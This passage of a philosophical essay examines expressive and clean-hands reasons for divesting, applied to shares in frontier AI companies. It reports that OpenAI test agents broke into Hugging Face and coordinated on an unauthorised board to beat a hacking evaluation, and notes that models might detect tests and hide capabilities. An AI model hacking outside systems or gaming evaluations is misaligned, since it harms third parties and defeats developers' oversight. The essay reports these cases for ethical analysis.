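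The numbers are invented, and Nozick had no rule for setting the weights, though he said he would welcome one. But his account does help explain some conduct. He thought that persisting with an act despite strong evidence that it lacks its supposed effect is often a sign of a symbolic motive. Some of the German investors whom Heeb and colleagues surveyed may have had such a motive, since most of them still chose the green fund after hearing how little the experts thought it achieved. Nozick also observed that people care more about removing the last instance of an evil than the one before it. A fund that sells its last tobacco share may hardly change its portfolio, but its managers can call it tobacco-free only after that sale.

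Nozick knew that symbols can be dangerous. People have died in duels to maintain their honour, and he suspected that some drug laws survive because they symbolise reducing drug use, whether or not they reduce it. He thought that when a symbolic act does serious damage, a rational person would look for a less harmful symbol that is almost as satisfying.

A more basic limitation is that the account shows why selling can be rational for an investor who values what the sale symbolises, but not why anyone else should value it. Anderson's theory does better because it includes standards for judging the attitude as well as the act that expresses it.

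### Protest that cannot succeed

Most people think a victim who cannot stop an attacker may still scratch his face. But the usual rules of self-defence permit only harm that is necessary to avert the attack, and her scratch would not avert it. Several philosophers have answered that she is defending something else, such as her honour, dignity or moral standing. Flanigan (2023), in *Futile Resistance as Protest*, objects that dignity and moral standing are usually thought impossible to lose, so it is unclear how violence could defend either.

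Flanigan proposes instead that the victim is protesting. The victim rejects what the attacker is doing to her, which is a fitting response, as gratitude is to a kindness. A fitting response is more than permissible but less than obligatory. Flanigan's example is Frederick Douglass, who while enslaved told the "slave breaker" Covey that he would resist him, whatever happened. Douglass won the fight, but on Flanigan's view he would have been justified even if he had been sure to lose.

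A protest is fitting only if it is proportionate to the wrong, aimed at those responsible for it, and adequate, meaning strong enough. A polite objection may not be enough for a grave injustice, just as a mumbled "thanks" is not enough for someone who has saved your life. In *Radical Protest and Moral Justification* (Blog of the APA, 2025), Flanigan suggests that it is best to ask what radical protesters said and whether they said it well before asking what they achieved.

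Selling a share is in one respect easier to justify than scratching an attacker, because the sale usually hurts nobody. But it is often a poor protest by Flanigan's standards. An investor who sells on a stock exchange deals with an anonymous buyer who has done nothing to her, and the company's directors probably never hear about the sale. Moving $10,000 into a different fund is also a feeble way to object if she believes the company could kill thousands of people.

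Flanigan argues in *From Self-Defense to Violent Protest* that resistance to oppression can be fitting even when it is counterproductive. This is plausible when the protesters are the victims and mostly put themselves at risk, but much less plausible for investors, who usually protest on behalf of other people. If an investor's sale makes a dangerous company more dangerous, the people near the plant bear the added risk, and nobody has asked them whether they want her to protest this way.

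Parry (2023), in *What's the Point of Protest?*, considers the London march of February 2003, when about 1.5 million people protested against the invasion of Iraq but failed to prevent it. Their slogan, "Not in My Name", can sound self-centred. Parry defends it by arguing that the British government had justified the war partly as a way of protecting British citizens, and that the marchers were refusing to be used as a justification.

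Parry compares this with divestment. Suppose a government evicts people to make room for a shopping centre, and says it will provide jobs for the young. Tammy opposes the project, but her pension fund invests heavily in the company behind it. Gina also opposes it and has no investments, but she is young and unemployed, so the government claims to be acting for her sake. Parry thinks both women's integrity is at stake. Tammy can protect hers by moving her pension, and Gina by publicly disowning the project.

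Shareholders can be in both positions at once, because directors often defend a risky project by saying that they owe it to the shareholders. Anyone who owns even one share can truthfully reply that the directors are not pursuing the project for her. But like Gina, she can say this without selling. Selling only stops the directors from counting her among the people they claim to serve, and they can still cite the other shareholders.

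Tena Thau, in a reply on the LSE's philosophy blog, thinks people should divest because divestment works. Thau believes that if we knew in advance that a campaign could not make a difference, joining it would no longer seem morally valuable, though it might still feel good. Thau also worries that people who have avoided taking part in a harm will feel they have done enough and stop trying to end it.

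The guest who stays seated during the toast knows that her gesture will achieve nothing, yet it still seems worth making. This is a counterexample to the claim that futile gestures are pointless. Thau is more convincing about how much such gestures matter. The war killed over 300,000 people, and whether the protesters kept their integrity matters very little compared with those deaths. An investor with one free afternoon should spend it lobbying for a safety law, if the law has any real chance of passing, rather than writing a statement about why she sold.

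### Expression and signalling

Thau accepts that divestment campaigns have little or no direct effect on share prices, but notes that they can work by attracting media attention and creating stigma. An investor who divests for this reason is sending a signal, and cares about what her audience will come to believe and do. A purely expressive reason would still apply if she changed nobody's mind.

An investor usually has both kinds of reason, so they are easy to confuse, but they can conflict. Suppose an announcement would provoke the company's admirers into buying more of its shares. An investor who only wants to signal should then keep quiet, while one who wants to express her disapproval still has a reason to speak, although the harm may outweigh it.

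If an endowment's trustees sell their shares in a hazardous venture and tell no one, they send no signal, except that a few traders may take the sale as an opinion about the price. The trustees may still express an attitude, since on Anderson and Pildes's account a person can express something without communicating it. But they have not protested in Flanigan's sense, because they have not addressed anyone. If the secret sale seems worthwhile, this is probably because the trustees want clean hands or to avoid taint, not because of what the sale expresses.

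If the trustees announce that they sold because the company endangers people, most of the meaning is in the announcement. The sale makes the announcement more credible, particularly if selling was expensive. The announcement is less credible if the share price had just tripled and every analyst was recommending a sale. One test of how far the trustees' reason is expressive is whether they would still want to publish the statement if everyone who would read it already agreed with it, as in Appiah's pure case. It would be useless as a signal, but they might still want to publish it, as people at a funeral say things about the dead that everyone present already knows.

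An announced refusal to buy is different again. The trustees of another endowment have never owned the shares and now declare that they never will. They have no holding to dissociate themselves from, and not owning a particular company's shares is normal. Their declaration could still be as effective a signal as a sale, or more effective if the company is looking for investors. What it expresses depends on whether they might really have bought the shares. If the company had invited them to join a funding round, refusing in public would be like turning down an honour from a government one despises. The refusal would express much less if they only ever buy government bonds, because they would not have bought the shares anyway.

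### What fixes the meaning of a share

Jonker (2026) points out in *A Dilemma for Expressive Arguments Against Markets* that the word "meaning" is ambiguous. Smoke on the horizon can indicate a fire, because fire causes smoke. It can also represent a call to war, but only where people use it as one. Critics who say that owning a share means not caring about a company's victims could be making either kind of claim.

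Some people who say that owning a share expresses an attitude may mean that ownership indicates indifference, which is a factual claim about shareholders that needs checking. A shareholder who keeps her shares in order to propose safety resolutions is evidence against it. Others may mean that ownership represents approval, but that depends on a convention, which people can change.

Jonker also describes acts that commit a person to an attitude. Someone who says "thank you" commits herself to being grateful, and is insincere if she isn't. Jonker thinks market exchange consists of acts of this general kind, but that what they express is not objectionable in itself. Whether it becomes objectionable depends on how a particular market interacts with other social practices.

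An investor who buys a share commits herself to paying for it, but doesn't seem to commit herself to admiring the company. A trustee who signs a statement condemning the company does commit herself to an attitude. Publicly refusing a share therefore seems to have a much clearer meaning than owning one, which helps people who want to refuse and makes it harder for them to accuse everyone else of endorsing the company.

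### Should people change what a share means?

Even if people do take ownership as support for a company, they might be better off if they stopped. Brennan and Jaworski (2015) make this argument about markets in general in *Markets without Symbolic Limits*. Critics often say that buying and selling certain things, such as kidneys, expresses disrespect. Brennan and Jaworski reply that societies construct the meaning of money and markets, and that some of these meanings are harmful. If paying for kidneys would save lives and wrong nobody, and the only objection is what payment expresses, then people should change what they take payment to express and leave the market alone. In an extract on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians (2015), they write that when there is no other objection to a market, its consequences are the main standard for judging a culture's symbols.

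The argument might apply to a pension fund that would earn an extra $100 million over twenty years by holding certain hazardous ventures. Refusing to hold them would protect nobody, and the only objection to holding them is that the public would take it as approval. On this argument, it would be better for the public to stop taking it that way. This doesn't seem impossible, since few people think that someone who owns a government bond endorses everything the government does.

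Brennan and Jaworski's reply applies only where there is no objection besides the expressive one. A hazardous venture endangers people, but that is an objection to what the company does. Whether it extends to someone who buys the shares second-hand depends on the arguments about complicity and taint. If those arguments fail, the expressive objection is the only one left, and the reply applies in full.

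Several philosophers have tried to find a meaning that doesn't depend on convention. In a reply quoted in *Some Commentary on the Semiotics of Markets* (Bleeding Heart Libertarians, 2016), Dan Layman grants that market symbols vary between cultures and matter less than the benefits of markets. But he argues that many expressive objections are about the wrong attitude that some transactions are said to embody toward what is for sale, not about symbols. The man who owns the chemical company because it skimps on safety has such an attitude, since he treats the town's danger as a source of income whatever his culture thinks about shares. Layman's argument applies less well to an investor who doesn't think of the danger this way.

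Sparks argues in *Can't Buy Me Love* that market exchanges always express preferences, in any culture. This is true of shares too, but the preference may not reveal much. An investor who buys at $40 prefers the share to $40. If she knew about the danger, she also shows that it didn't deter her, which is sometimes quite damning but sometimes means only that she doubted the evidence.

According to *Semiotic Limits to Markets Defended*, semiotic objections to markets rest on the meanings of particular goods and not on the meaning of markets. This may support objections to selling children or friendship, which mean a great deal to people apart from any market, more than it supports objections to owning shares, which have hardly any meaning outside a market.

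Maguire and Brown, in *Markets, Interpersonal Practices, and Signal Distortion*, instead defend some of these norms by their consequences. People rely on certain behaviour as signals when dealing with each other, so ignoring the norms does harm. Something similar could be true of exclusion. If respected funds exclude companies only for intolerable conduct, the public learns something useful from a refusal to hold one. That information would be lost if everyone agreed to treat ownership as meaningless.

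On balance, Brennan and Jaworski have a good argument against expensive exclusions but a poor one against cheap ones, since avoiding a cheap exclusion is little reason to persuade the public to see ownership differently. When exclusion is expensive, changing a whole society's habits may be impractical, but Jonker notes that a person can take part in a market while denying that she endorses the message others find in it. A pension fund's managers can do this in the annual report.

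### Whether an index fund expresses anything

Investors often say that they own a company for its returns and not for the harm it does. Voters say much the same about candidates with repellent views, a kind of defence that Liberman calls "double endorsement" and examines in *But I Voted for Him for Other Reasons!*. The defence is more convincing when the good can be separated from the bad. An investor can sensibly say that she owns a conglomerate for its trains and not for its landmines, but she can't say this about a company that only makes landmines.

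Someone who owns an index fund can say that she hasn't endorsed anything. She bought the whole market because she had no view about which companies to own. Nobody who learns that she owns the fund concludes that she admires a particular small company in it. At most she expresses a preference for low fees and diversification.

Doing nothing doesn't usually express anything, but sometimes it can. *Silence as complicity and action as silence* (2024) holds that silence can amount to complicity in workplaces where many people knew about sexual harassment or negligence and said nothing. Silence seems to mean more when somebody is waiting for an answer. If the chair of a meeting asks for objections, anyone who stays quiet lets the motion through, whereas someone sitting quietly on a train expresses nothing.

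Similarly, a saver who has never heard of a hazardous venture says nothing about it by owning an index fund that includes it. But suppose that members of a pension scheme petition the trustees to drop the venture, and an otherwise identical fund without it is available at the same price. If the trustees keep the old fund and don't explain why, the members can fairly take that as the trustees' answer to the petition.

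Excluding some companies can also suggest approval of the ones a fund keeps. Managers of a fund that owns every company imply nothing about any particular one, but once they exclude tobacco and coal on ethical grounds, people can reasonably infer that they looked at the other companies and found them acceptable. Managers who start an exclusion list should therefore expect questions about every notorious company that isn't on it.

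### Scandal

Catholic moral theologians have long worried that an act that may be harmless in itself can set a bad example. They use the word "scandal" to mean conduct that leads someone else into wrong, not public outrage. The Catechism of the Catholic Church treats scandal as especially grave when the person who causes it has authority, or when those who might follow are weak.

In his first letter to the Corinthians, Paul discusses Christians who ate meat that pagans had offered to idols. They reasoned that idols are nothing, so the meat was ordinary. Paul agreed about the idols, but he worried that less confident believers might eat the meat too while still thinking it idolatry, and so act against their own consciences.

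A financially sophisticated investor can be like the Christians who ate the meat. She knows that buying existing shares gives the company no money, so she sees nothing wrong with owning shares in a hazardous venture. A neighbour who respects her judgement hears that she owns them, decides that the business must be all right, and puts his savings into the company's next funding round.

Scandal resembles signalling because both concern an act's influence on other people. But Thomas Aquinas thought that a person could give scandal even if nobody followed the example, as long as the act was wrong, or looked wrong, and was apt to lead others astray. He also thought that when a good act might confuse the weak, one should sometimes conceal or postpone it until one has explained it, but that one need not do this for people who take offence out of malice.

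This gives most small investors no reason to sell, since nobody else knows what they own. It applies to people and institutions whose example others follow, such as a bishop, a famous university or a scientist who campaigns about the danger in question. Even they can often address it by explaining why they own the shares, although an explanation that depends on the difference between primary and secondary markets may not reach everyone who hears about the shares.

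### When an expressive reason has force

An investor has a serious expressive reason only if other people can recognise what her act means. *The Problem of Moral Justification* attributes a requirement of this kind to Anderson, who holds that people express how they value something by following shared norms, which let others see what they are doing. Selling shares every 6 August in memory of Hiroshima, without telling anyone, is a private ritual that doesn't meet the requirement, but an investor who sells and publishes her reasons can easily meet it. Merely owning a share often doesn't, because many people own shares for many different reasons.

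She also needs a real connection to the company. She might own its shares, have been invited to invest, or belong to an institution that holds the shares. If the directors say they are acting on her behalf, that also connects her to them. These connections vary in strength. A lead investor who walks out of a funding round has much more to dissociate herself from than a saver with $10 in the company through an index fund.

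Finally, she has to be sincere. She can express an attitude she doesn't have, as a musician can play sad music without being sad, but her reason for doing so is then of a different kind. If a fund's managers announce an exclusion only to attract customers, their reason is marketing, and they would have just as much reason to announce the opposite if customers preferred it. Sincerity also involves behaving consistently elsewhere, so a fund that sells a company's shares but keeps the same exposure through a derivative could be accused of hypocrisy.

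An investor who meets these conditions has a better reason to speak than to sell, since an unexplained sale would express very little. Selling matters mainly because it makes her words more believable, and what she does afterwards matters for the same reason. If a university's trustees sell $10 million of shares, denounce the company as a danger to the public, and then name a building after its chief executive, people will reasonably assume that the naming reflects the trustees' real view of the company and the denunciation does not.

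## Whether these reasons apply to frontier AI

Investors who refuse shares in a tobacco company can point to people its products have killed. Those who refuse shares in a frontier AI company mostly object that it is risking everyone's life. The catastrophe they fear has not happened and may never happen. The taint and clean-hands arguments both depend on a wrong having been done, so they give these investors a reason to refuse only if taking the risk is itself wrong.

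### A risk that nobody agreed to

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, argues that it is. Suppose you are in a taxi with your two closest relatives when a drawbridge ahead begins to lift. You would refuse the driver's offer to jump it, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 per cent risk of killing everyone in the car.

Häggström compares the driver to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who in August 2025 was about to decide whether to release the model GPT-5. In Altman's case, nobody knew the probability of catastrophe, far more was at stake, and hardly any of the people at risk had been able to refuse, whereas the driver at least asked permission. Häggström thinks each of these differences gives Altman more reason for restraint than the driver has. His argument about the stakes is too hasty, because a widely used AI model can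 also do vastly more good than saving a family five minutes. But he seems right about permission. OpenAI did release GPT-5 and no catastrophe followed, but that is little evidence that the risk was acceptable, since most drunk drivers also get home safely.

The people building frontier AI have publicly acknowledged the risk. Häggström notes that Altman described the worst case in 2023 as "lights out for all of us", and that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, put the risk at 10 to 25 per cent that year. Both signed an open letter about the risk of extinction from AI, as did Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Even the low end of Amodei's range is ten times the risk that the taxi driver proposed.

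Häggström asks for collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it, rather than a veto for every person. Informed consent in medicine includes the right to opt out, but if everyone could opt out of every engineering project that might affect them, nobody could build anything large. Collective consent is still a demanding standard, which cars probably never met, but the people who sold the first cars did not say that cars might end the human race. The lack of consent matters more as the risk grows, and hardly matters when the risk is negligible.

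### What the builders can reply

People often accept a risk from others in exchange for a benefit, as they do with traffic. AI might bring medical cures and greater wealth to many of the people it endangers, but the results so far fall short of these hopes. In August 2026 Amodei wrote that the most accurate criticism of AI companies, including his own, was that they had not yet delivered on their big promises to benefit the world, according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026). His concession is about the past, though, and a risk can be worth taking for its probable future benefits.

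In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explains why he is about to join Anthropic even though he gives this technology a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's entire future. He believes that the expected medical and economic benefits do not currently justify that risk, and that no private company should be in a position to impose it.

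The builders can also point out that experts disagree enormously about the danger. Someone who reasonably believes a risk is negligible isn't reckless to take it. Häggström answers that developers must show the risk is small before they release a model, and he doubts that their tests can show this. No finite number of tests covers everything users might do, and a capable model might recognise a test and hide what it can do. He seems right about the burden of proof, since a drug company may not sell a pill merely because chemists disagree about whether it is poisonous. Disagreement among experts is also a poor excuse for a chief executive whose own estimate of the risk is 10 per cent.

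Carlsmith thinks the only viable justification for trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, is that someone else will build it otherwise. Glover's weapons scientist offered the same excuse. Carlsmith doubts the reply that each company should stop because it should act as it wants all of them to act. Some competitors say they will go ahead whatever anyone else does, so one company's restraint would not lead them to stop.

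But the excuse covers only a company that really is more careful than the one that would replace it, and that can't be true of every company. Häggström, drawing on an earlier history of the industry, writes that DeepMind's founders wanted to create superintelligence for the benefit of humanity, that OpenAI was founded by people who distrusted DeepMind, and that Anthropic and then xAI were founded by people who distrusted OpenAI. Each group had a reason to think it would do better, and together they produced a race among four companies.

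A last reply is that the dangerous systems do not exist yet, so a company that sells today's models is not imposing a risk of catastrophe, just as a man building a fast car in his garage is not speeding. This is the best reply for a company that would stop in time. It is less convincing if the company intends to keep going, and it assumes that nothing dangerous can happen during development.

The case that AI builders are already wronging people looks strong against those who think the risk is several per cent and are no safer than their rivals. It is weaker against a builder who makes the outcome safer than it would otherwise be and is ready to support a general halt. If the true risk is a small fraction of 1 per cent, reasonable people can think that nobody is being wronged.

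### The record in 2026

Anthropic publishes reports on the catastrophic risks its models pose. In May, METR (2026), an institute that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the part of the February report about models that automate research and development. METR judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, and expected Anthropic to revise it. Anthropic's next report, in August, was 186 pages long. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, it covered automated research, chemical and biological weapons, and misalignment in high-stakes settings, where a model might pursue aims its developers did not intend.

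Anthropic has published a long account of how it might cause a catastrophe and let outsiders criticise it. Few hazardous ventures do this, and it counts in Anthropic's favour. Also, a bad argument that a risk is low is not evidence that the risk is high. But if the builder has to show that the risk is acceptable, as Häggström believes, an inadequate argument is not enough.

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR's investigation found that roughly 700 agents had attacked the platform over six days, although people first thought that one or two were responsible, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, trying to work out how to get past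 a common hacking evaluation. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening.

The agents were trying to beat a test, and the damage was tiny compared with what people fear from AI. Still, the break-in weakens the reply about the garage, because it happened during testing and harmed another company that had not agreed to take part. Critics of OpenAI can also point to it as a wrong that has already occurred, without estimating the chance of extinction.

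How much the break-in should trouble a shareholder depends partly on when she bought her shares. Someone who already owned shares in a company with a stake in OpenAI could compare herself to the athlete who learns that her teammates are doping. Someone who buys now is closer to the cocaine buyer, who could foresee the harm, because she knows that companies like OpenAI run large numbers of agents that can hack and that these companies sometimes lose track of their agents.

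Public opinion also bears on consent. Häggström reads the polls as showing that a silent majority, at least in the West, wants to slow the race to superintelligence. Poll answers are not a considered democratic decision, but they make it harder to claim that people have tacitly agreed. They are much weaker evidence of what it means to own the shares. A person can want the government to slow AI down while her own pension fund is heavily invested in technology companies, and she would hardly take her neighbour's pension as a sign of support for the race.

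### Selling out of the end of humanity

People who fear AI have argued among themselves about whether to own shares in AI companies. One participant in a forum discussion called *Ethical AI investments?* had sold shares in Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta after watching an interview with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who expects superintelligent AI to kill everyone. The seller did not expect this to change anything, but did not want to "invest in the end of humanity".

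The phrase is slightly wrong, because nobody would profit from the end of humanity. A shareholder in an arms company can get rich from a war that kills other people, but a shareholder in an AI company would die in the catastrophe with everyone else. She still has a stake in the gamble, so her interests conflict with those of people who want it stopped. This is enough for the kind of taint that comes from having a stake in a wrongdoer's success, though sharing the danger makes her look better than someone who profits in safety.

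Most of the replies were about effects. One participant tried to estimate the effect of selling $300,000 of Microsoft shares. The company was buying back more shares than it issued, so a lower share price would save it money. The participant therefore looked at borrowing costs, and guessed that if the price fell from $300 to $100, Microsoft would pay 4 per cent interest instead of 2. At that rate, a fall of one cent would cost it about $60,000 a year on its $60 billion of debt. If the sale lowered the price by a cent for a month, the cost would be $5,000, of which perhaps a tenth would otherwise have gone to AI. So the sale would cut spending on AI by about $500.

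These are guesses based on other guesses, as the participant admitted, but they are consistent with the very small effect reported in the finance research. Another participant pointed out that buying a computer does more for Nvidia than holding its shares. Someone who sells her shares to keep her hands clean and then buys a new graphics card is probably mistaken about whether owning the shares or buying the card helps the company more.

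The one objection that arithmetic could not answer came from a participant who saw little consequentialist reason to sell the shares. This participant still thought that choosing to profit from actions that might destroy humanity "seems wrong", in a way consequentialism does not adequately capture. The person who made the $500 estimate was happy for people to sell if owning the shares made them feel terrible, and counted the feeling as one more effect. Williams objected to treating George the chemist's opposition to weapons in this way. Someone who sells because she thinks the business is wrong may feel better afterwards, but that is not her reason for selling.

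### Funding a laboratory to influence it

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, has worried about AI for many years and has also funded its development. He led Anthropic's first large funding round, which raised $124 million. Anthropic's announcement promised work on safety and described the company's goal as building more capable and general AI systems, so Tallinn could see that he was funding both. Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups* reports that he was ambivalent about this and thinks he failed.

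Tallinn has since defended a policy of investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety. Well-known founders can easily raise money, so he thinks Anthropic would have found other investors. He can give more away when he is richer, and his shares will be worth most if AI advances quickly, which is when he thinks people will most need his donations. He accepts that the policy has a practical weakness, because shares in a private company are hard to sell and he may still be holding his if the dangerous period comes soon.

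Wei Dai, a computer engineer who also fears AI, turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic. He mainly wanted to avoid signalling approval of the company's plans, or getting personally involved in something he believed increased the danger. He also worried that owning shares would bias what he thought and said about the company. When someone suggested that the stake might have grown 350-fold, Dai did not regret his choice, partly because he finds it hard to identify causes he can be confident won't do more harm than good.

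The claim that an investor should buy the shares and donate the profits depends on her knowing where to send the money. That is a reasonable assumption for malaria, but much less so for AI safety, where Anthropic itself was once a cause that careful people funded. She could still give the profits to a health charity, but that would not make AI safer.

Influence is another reason to invest, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that the money makes no difference. If any rich fund could have replaced Tallinn, his investment didn't speed the company up, but the founders also had little need to listen to him. To make both arguments, an investor has to show that the company would have raised the money without her but will behave better because she supplied it. Both could be true, since founders may prefer an investor who cares about safety and won't press them for quick profits, and they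 may then find it easier to act on their own good intentions. But nobody can check this, and an investor who wants a reason to invest will find it easy to believe.

Carlsmith makes the argument for an employee. He expected to help design the character of Anthropic's model Claude, meaning the values and rules the company tries to train into it. He thinks Anthropic is probably good for the world on balance, since it can share evidence of danger and push for better regulation. But he does not think his decision depends on this, because someone can do good inside an institution that does harm overall. He grants that it may still be impermissible to work there, and answers mainly with his intuition that certain people who do safety research at AI companies are acting rightly.

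That intuition is plausible for people whose whole job is to make the models safer, but it doesn't carry over well to shareholders. Carlsmith applies a rare skill to work that affects how the model behaves, whereas a shareholder contributes money, which the company already has plenty of. Carlsmith is also wary of relying on Anthropic to do the right thing when that would badly damage its business, which is when an investor's influence would be most valuable and hardest to use.

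The argument from influence therefore works best for an investor who leads an early round, gets real rights over the company in return, and says publicly what she would use them for. Someone who buys 50 shares on the stock exchange to have a voice in the company gains almost no influence over it.

Carlsmith handles the expressive problem better than most investors do. He worried that joining Anthropic would signal more approval of the company than he felt, so he published a long essay about what he thinks is wrong with it and its competitors. An investor could do the same. If she would be embarrassed to publish her concerns next to the announcement of her investment, people may reasonably doubt that she invested in order to raise them.

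### Do holdings bias judgement?

Readers of Carlsmith's essay asked why he accepted shares as part of his pay. They thought a person who helps judge whether an AI system is safe shouldn't stand to lose a fortune if the answer is no. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real, especially for a decision as large as dropping out of the AI race. He accepted the shares anyway, at least for the time being, partly for what he could donate and partly for the freedom and security the money would give him and his family.

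Another Anthropic employee replied that the shares accounted for a tiny fraction of any bias and that colleagues and status mattered far more. Several readers were not persuaded, because people are often unaware of what influences them. One suggested that owning shares could even be useful inside the company, because a colleague who says everyone must give up some money is more persuasive when she will lose money too.

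The employee may well be right that friends are a stronger influence than money, but that is a reason to worry about both. Promising the shares to charity doesn't solve the problem either. An employee described a binding pledge to give half of them away. This removes some of the personal gain, but a donor with plans for the money still wants the share price to rise.

An ordinary shareholder doesn't decide whether a model is safe, but she votes, talks to people and forms opinions about regulation. A large holding in AI companies gives her a motive to believe that the danger is exaggerated and that a pause would be a mistake. This is a difference-making reason to sell, since it concerns how owning the shares affects her. Unlike the usual difference-making reason, it still applies if someone else buys the shares, unless the buyer has more influence than she does. It also gives people who don't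 believe in taint a practical reason to think her stake in the company's success matters.

The reason is strongest for a minister, a safety researcher or a journalist who covers AI. It has no force for a retired dentist with $10 in an AI company through an index fund, but it may have some if a fifth of her pension is in AI companies and she is deciding how to vote on a law to restrain them.

### Money from the Gulf

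Discussions of taint are usually about whether a bad company can taint its investors, but in 2025 Amodei had to consider whether bad investors could taint his company. In a message to staff obtained by WIRED, he wrote that Anthropic would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar, although this would enrich dictators. The Decoder's *Anthropic's CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* quotes him explaining that he thought "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on, and that he was not thrilled about it.

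He is right about the principle, which is far too strict. Even a baker's success benefits any criminals who buy the bread. A company listed on a stock exchange can't choose who owns its shares, so a dictator could benefit from its success by buying some.

The investor's stake in the company's success doesn't explain the problem either. A ruler who owns part of a company wants it to do well, but his ownership doesn't give the company an interest in keeping his prisons full. The company has something like that interest only if it depends on him, for example because it hopes he will fund its next round and so wants him to stay rich and in power. A company that raises billions of dollars every year or two might easily come to depend on an investor in this way.

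In primary investment, the company and the investor choose each other, whereas a dictator can buy shares through a broker without the company's agreement. A company that asks him for money helps him make a profit, perhaps helps his reputation, and uses money that he may control only because nobody can vote him out. People in the raffle experiments were less keen on prize money from a company accused of misconduct, and they might reasonably be less keen on a dictator's money too.

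The more serious charge concerns integrity. Amodei had argued that democracies need to set the terms on which powerful AI enters the world. Someone who believes this and gives authoritarian governments a share in the profits has to explain why the two are compatible. He could say that a passive shareholder sets no terms, and that a democratic company short of money wouldn't set any either. This might be correct, but it is also the argument that someone worse will otherwise win the race. Each company has used that argument for itself, and it could excuse almost any compromise. On Calhoun's view of integrity, Amodei should at least have made the argument in public, rather than in a message that leaked.

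None of this taints the company's other shareholders much. A university that owns the same stock as an emir has no stake in how he governs, just as it has no stake in the affairs of its bank's other customers.

### One investor at 5 per cent and at 0.1 per cent

An investor owns $30,000 of shares in a company that builds frontier AI. She bought them on the stock exchange and has no influence over the company. She thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the industry will cause a catastrophe in the next 20 years. On the simplifying assumption that it would kill all eight billion people, the expected number of deaths is 400 million. If she thought the chance was 0.1 per cent, it would be 8 million.

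The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has suggested calling the highest risk of extinction that a person would accept in return for continued AI development their Faust parameter. His own is 2 per cent, which falls between her two estimates. Häggström doesn't state his, but warns against applying such a number to each new model separately. At a risk of 2 per cent per release, humanity would be more likely to be extinct than alive after 35 releases.

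His warning affects the lower estimate too. If she means that each major release carries a risk of 0.1 per cent, and she expects 50 of them, then the total risk is

$$1 - 0.999^{50} \approx 0.049$$

or almost 5 per cent. She would hold both estimates at once without contradicting herself. So before she takes comfort in the smaller number, she needs to know what it is a probability of. From here on, both numbers refer to the whole industry over 20 years.

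Her difference-making reason shrinks in exact proportion to the probability. If the forum estimate for Microsoft is roughly right for her company, selling $30,000 of shares cuts AI spending by about $50. Suppose that the industry will spend $5 trillion in total and that each dollar contributes equally to the danger. Her $50 is then one part in 100 billion, and keeping the shares causes

$$10^{-11} \times 400{,}000{,}000 = 0.004$$

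expected deaths. That is as bad as a 1 in 250 chance of killing one person, which is more than most people would guess from such a tiny effect. At 0.1 per cent, it is a 1 in 12,500 chance.

The assumption that every dollar adds equally to the danger is crude, since some of the money pays for safety research and some for wasted electricity. Even if she accepts it, selling the shares does little good. If a good health charity can save a life for about $5,000, she could do as much good by keeping them and donating $20, or 40 cents on the lower estimate.

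The arithmetic is very different for an investor deciding whether to put $1 billion into a private funding round. If nobody would replace her money, the same assumptions give 80,000 expected deaths at 5 per cent and 1,600 at 0.1 per cent. If others would supply all but a hundredth of it, the figures are 800 and 16. Even on the lowest figure, she would need to be very confident that she could influence the company for the better.

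The clean-hands reason doesn't shrink in proportion to the risk. It depends on whether the company is wronging people and whether owning shares makes the investor complicit, as Langtry's argument from authorisation implies. At 5 per cent, each person's risk of dying is about 1 in 400 a year, and a company that imposes such a risk without asking needs a better justification than most AI companies have. At 0.1 per cent, it is 1 in 20,000, which is lower than an American's yearly risk of dying on the roads. People accept that risk from other drivers because they want to drive too, and something similar might justify the lower AI risk if the benefits reach the people it endangers. But a road accident doesn't kill everyone at once, and drivers have to obey rules that voters can change. The investor could still reasonably object that the company has asked nobody and checked too little, though it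 isn't obvious that this should stop her from owning a share.

Taint also requires a wrong, but some taint may remain even on the lower estimate of the risk, because of what the builders themselves believe. Suppose a man points a gun at a crowd and pulls the trigger, thinking there is a 10 per cent chance that it is loaded. A bystander who knows that it almost certainly isn't loaded has little reason to be afraid, but she wouldn't want to be his business partner. An investor who puts the risk from frontier AI at 0.1 per cent might feel the same about an executive who puts it at 10 per cent and keeps building. The executive's best defence is that others would build it if he didn't, and that he is building it more safely than they would.

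Her integrity-based reason not to own the shares depends more on her history than on her estimate of the risk. If she has spent years campaigning for a halt to AI development, owning them conflicts with that work. If her estimate then falls to 0.1 per cent, she will probably stop campaigning, which would end the conflict. Someone who has never done anything about AI has little integrity at stake in owning the shares, even if she puts the risk at 5 per cent, though at that estimate she might ask herself why she has done nothing.

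The size of the risk also affects what she can sincerely express. If it is 5 per cent, she can sell, publish her reasons and call the industry reckless. At 0.1 per cent she can't honestly call it reckless, but she can still say that companies should not take even a small risk with everyone's life without asking. Other people can recognise either message, and she can deliver the second just as well while keeping her shares.

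The worry about bias applies to the risk estimate itself. An investor has fewer reasons to sell if she puts the risk at 0.1 per cent than if she puts it at 5 per cent, so if she wants to keep her shares, she has a motive to arrive at the lower number. If her estimate fell from 5 per cent to 0.1 per cent in the year the shares tripled, she should ask someone who owns none to review her reasons for lowering it.

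## Whose conscience a pension fund or endowment acts on

Unlike an investor who sells her own AI shares, a pension trustee who sells gives up other people's returns, and many of those people may see nothing wrong with the company. Institutions own much of the stock market, so it matters whether they too can have reasons of clean hands and integrity, and who should pay when they act on them.

### What integrity could mean for a fund

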